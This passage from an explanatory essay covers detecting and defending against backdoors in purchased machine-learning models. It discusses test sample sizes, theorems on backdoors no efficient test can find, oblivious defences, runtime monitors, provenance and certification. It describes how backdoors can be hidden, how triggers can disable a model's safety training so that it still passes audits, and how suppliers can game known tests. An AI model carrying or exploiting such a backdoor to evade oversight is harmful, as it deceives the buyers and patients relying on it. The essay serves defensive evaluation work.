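The same formula applies to false positives. A detector that correctly clears all six clean models in a test could still have a false positive rate of up to 39%, which would mean nearly 400 false alarms among the government's 990 clean models.

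To support a claim of at least 90% detection and at most 5% false positives, a detector would need to classify at least 29 backdoored and 59 clean models without error. A test of that size is feasible, but requiring a perfect result would reject some good detectors. A detector that misses only 2% of backdoors has a 44% chance of missing at least one of the 29. A larger test can allow a few mistakes. If a detector catches 57 of 60 backdoored models, the best estimate of its miss rate is 5%, with an upper bound of about 12%.

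These bounds account only for random sampling error. They assume that the backdoors in real deliveries resemble those in the test, but an attacker may choose a kind that the test doesn't include. If the rules allow unlimited resubmission, a dishonest supplier can also keep submitting new backdoored models. If each has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 65%. The testing body should therefore limit the number of attempts and tell buyers about failed ones.

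### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

More test models would not help against every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest supplier can plant backdoors that no efficient detector can find. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that outsources a classifier for loan applications. The supplier keeps a secret key that lets it get any rejected application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount. Without the key, nobody can find out which changes work.

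There are two main results, with different conditions:

- For any classifier, the supplier can plant a backdoor that is undetectable to someone who can only submit inputs and see the answers. Such a tester can't find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist.
- For certain simple models, the backdoor is undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. The proofs cover random Fourier features, a method that trains a classifier on randomly generated features, and a type of network with a single hidden layer. They assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm. For random Fourier features, these are lattice problems, which cryptographers also use to build encryption.

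In the second case, the supplier uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers the method needs.

The first result applies to buyers who can reach a model only through the supplier's interface, and is a strong reason to demand the weights. The second doesn't cover the large language models that most buyers now want, so it leaves open whether someone with the weights of such a model could find a backdoor in it. It is also consistent with TrojAI's high scores, which were for ordinary backdoors that the testers had mostly planted with poisoned data. But it rules out a universal detector, because any efficient method must fail on at least the backdoors it describes. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted supplier has to accept some risk of a backdoor.

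A defender has a better chance of finding a backdoor when the attacker can only poison data. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that if a model can learn the rule for which inputs are triggers from a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with the same number of examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, so the backdoor doesn't work. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked.

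This would be more useful after an attack, when investigators have examples of triggered inputs, than in an acceptance test, where nobody has any. Kaneko also limits the claim to reconstructing the rule, which is a different problem from detecting a backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

One reply to the 2022 theorem is that a buyer may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

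One example is a program that adds numbers but gives a wrong answer for 15% of inputs. To add 20 and 30 safely, the user picks a random number, such as 7, asks the program for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7, and then asks it to add the results, 27 and 23. Someone who had corrupted the sum 20 + 30 couldn't predict which sums the user would ask for instead. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so if the user repeats this with many random numbers, the most common result is almost certainly correct.

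A defender can replace an input that an attacker might have chosen with random ones, run the machine-learning model on those, and combine its answers. The defender only needs to be able to query the model, and doesn't have to assume anything about how the attacker altered it.

The method requires a suitable task, such as addition, where 20 + 30 has a known relation to the random sums. The proofs in the 2024 paper cover tasks in which the correct answers come close to a linear or polynomial function, or to one of a class that includes shallow decision trees. Nurses' notes have no known equivalent, since no formula connects the urgency of one patient to that of randomly chosen others. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models.

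According to the 2024 paper, randomised smoothing isn't a reliable substitute because an attacker can corrupt the model's answers to all the slightly altered inputs that smoothing relies on.

### When defence is possible

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, asked a different question: can a defender recognise the trigger when it arrives? Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

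1. The attacker chooses a clean model and the distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored model that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the clean model on almost all other inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and has to decide which.

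A defender can try to learn the model's normal behaviour from its answers to random inputs, predict its answer to a suspicious input and compare the prediction with the actual answer. This is easier with a backdoor that fewer inputs trigger, because the answers to the random inputs are less likely to have been altered.

If computing power is unlimited, whether a defence works depends on the share of inputs on which the two models differ and on the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of models is by the largest number of inputs to which its models can assign every possible combination of labels. Defence works reliably when the share multiplied by the VC dimension is close to zero. For example, if the VC dimension is 1,000 and a backdoor changes one answer in a million, the product is 0.001.

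A defender with realistic computing power can defend any class of models that an efficient algorithm can learn. For small decision trees, defence can be faster than learning if all inputs are equally likely. But Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for the class of all reasonably sized circuits, which can represent any computation that finishes in reasonable time. The theorem doesn't settle whether defence is possible for the particular networks that ordinary training produces.

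The guarantees also assume that the trigger is chosen at random. Real attackers choose their own, and Christiano and colleagues explain that an attacker who could do so in their game would easily plant an undetectable backdoor. Their results therefore indicate which models are easier to defend, but a buyer couldn't cite them as proof that a particular model is safe.

### Provenance, warranties, monitoring and audits

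Because no test can cover every backdoor, buyers also need other kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test certificate | A detector with known error rates passed these weights | Backdoors unlike those in the test, and changes made later |
| Signed provenance | The file is the one the developer released | A backdoor that was there when the developer signed |
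| Supplier warranty | The supplier will pay for certain losses | Almost everything about the weights |
| Runtime monitoring | A particular input or answer looks abnormal | Triggers that look normal |
| Independent audit | The supplier's records and access controls match its claims | Poison in public data, or a well-hidden insider |

To sign a model, the developer calculates a cryptographic hash of the file and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed this exact file. The developer can sign a list of training data and earlier versions in the same way. Like a hash alone, a signature reveals altered copies but not a backdoor that was already in the original. Test certificates would also be more useful if the testing body signed the hash of the weights it tested, because a buyer could then check that the delivered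 file was the same one.

A stronger form of provenance would be a mathematical proof that the supplier carried out the agreed training. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss this in the 2022 paper as a possible answer to their own theorem. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers, which the customer could supply, for example. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. The approach suits only customers who rent computing power and decide everything else themselves, because a buyer who relies on the supplier's expertise has no agreed procedure to check against. Even a valid proof wouldn't help if the agreed data were poisoned.

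A warranty gives the supplier a financial reason to be careful and may compensate the buyer after an attack. It works best when the buyer can show that the model had a backdoor, which is difficult without the trigger. A supplier could also argue that the fault was a natural trojan, so the contract should cover harmful trigger-like behaviour whether or not anyone planted it.

Unlike an acceptance test, a runtime monitor receives the triggered input when an attacker uses the backdoor. Some monitoring methods also work without the model's weights. *ConfGuard* (2025) uses only the probability of the model's top choice for each token, which many commercial interfaces provide. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) adds a probe to users' prompts to detect triggers that switch off a model's safety training. According to the paper, a model with such a backdoor can pass a safety audit more easily than an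 openly unsafe one because it still refuses ordinary harmful requests.

However, base rates are a problem here too. A filter that blocks 0.1% of harmless requests would block 1,000 in every million. In a triage system, staff would need another way to rank the patients whose requests the filter blocked.

An audit is better suited to finding out who could have tampered with a model. Reese and colleagues mention a press report that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, allegedly sabotaged model training by altering code. Auditors might find evidence of such sabotage in access logs and records of code changes even if a detector found nothing unusual in the weights. But they depend on the records being complete, and a supplier that plants a backdoor can leave it out of them.

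### The case for a certification body

Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated AI red team or a certification body to test models rigorously before using them in critical systems. A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. They also call for standardised methods of testing AI security and regard TrojAI as a start.

A red team can follow up odd behaviour and think of triggers that fit the buyer's situation, such as a phrase that appears only on one hospital's forms. But if it finds nothing, the buyer can't tell how many backdoors a similar search would have missed. A certification body can measure how many backdoors a detector misses by running it on many hidden models. It can also spread the cost over many buyers, few of whom could afford to train 100 or more test models for each purchase.

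The main objection to a certificate is that it can create false confidence. A hospital manager may read "passed" as "no backdoor" and stop paying for monitoring. Attackers can also prepare for a known test, as entrants did in the Trojan Detection Challenge, so a certificate may be least reliable for systems from the most capable suppliers.

In the example with 1,000 models, if the detector catches 90% of backdoors, a pass lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.1%. But suppose half of the backdoors are of a kind that the test didn't include and the detector can't find. The real detection rate is then 45%, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 0.6%. The certificate would look the same in both cases, so a buyer who relied on the 90% figure would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of five or six.

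This problem would remain if nobody certified anything, because buyers would still rely on accuracy scores and suppliers' assurances, which are weaker evidence. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that a detector can always miss a backdoor. They recommend combining tests with provenance checks, runtime filtering and continuous monitoring, because no single safeguard is sufficient.

A certificate that gives only a "pass" is easy to misread. A more useful one would identify the weights by their hash, list the kinds of trigger and the lowest ASR in the test, and give both error rates with the number of models used to measure each. It would also name the kinds of backdoor that were not tested and expire when the weights change. For the triage system, it might report that the detector caught 57 of 60 models with fixed-phrase triggers, wrongly flagged 4 of 100 clean ones, and was not tested on triggers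 that depend on a topic or a patient's circumstances. The hospital would then know which risks it still has to cover by other means.
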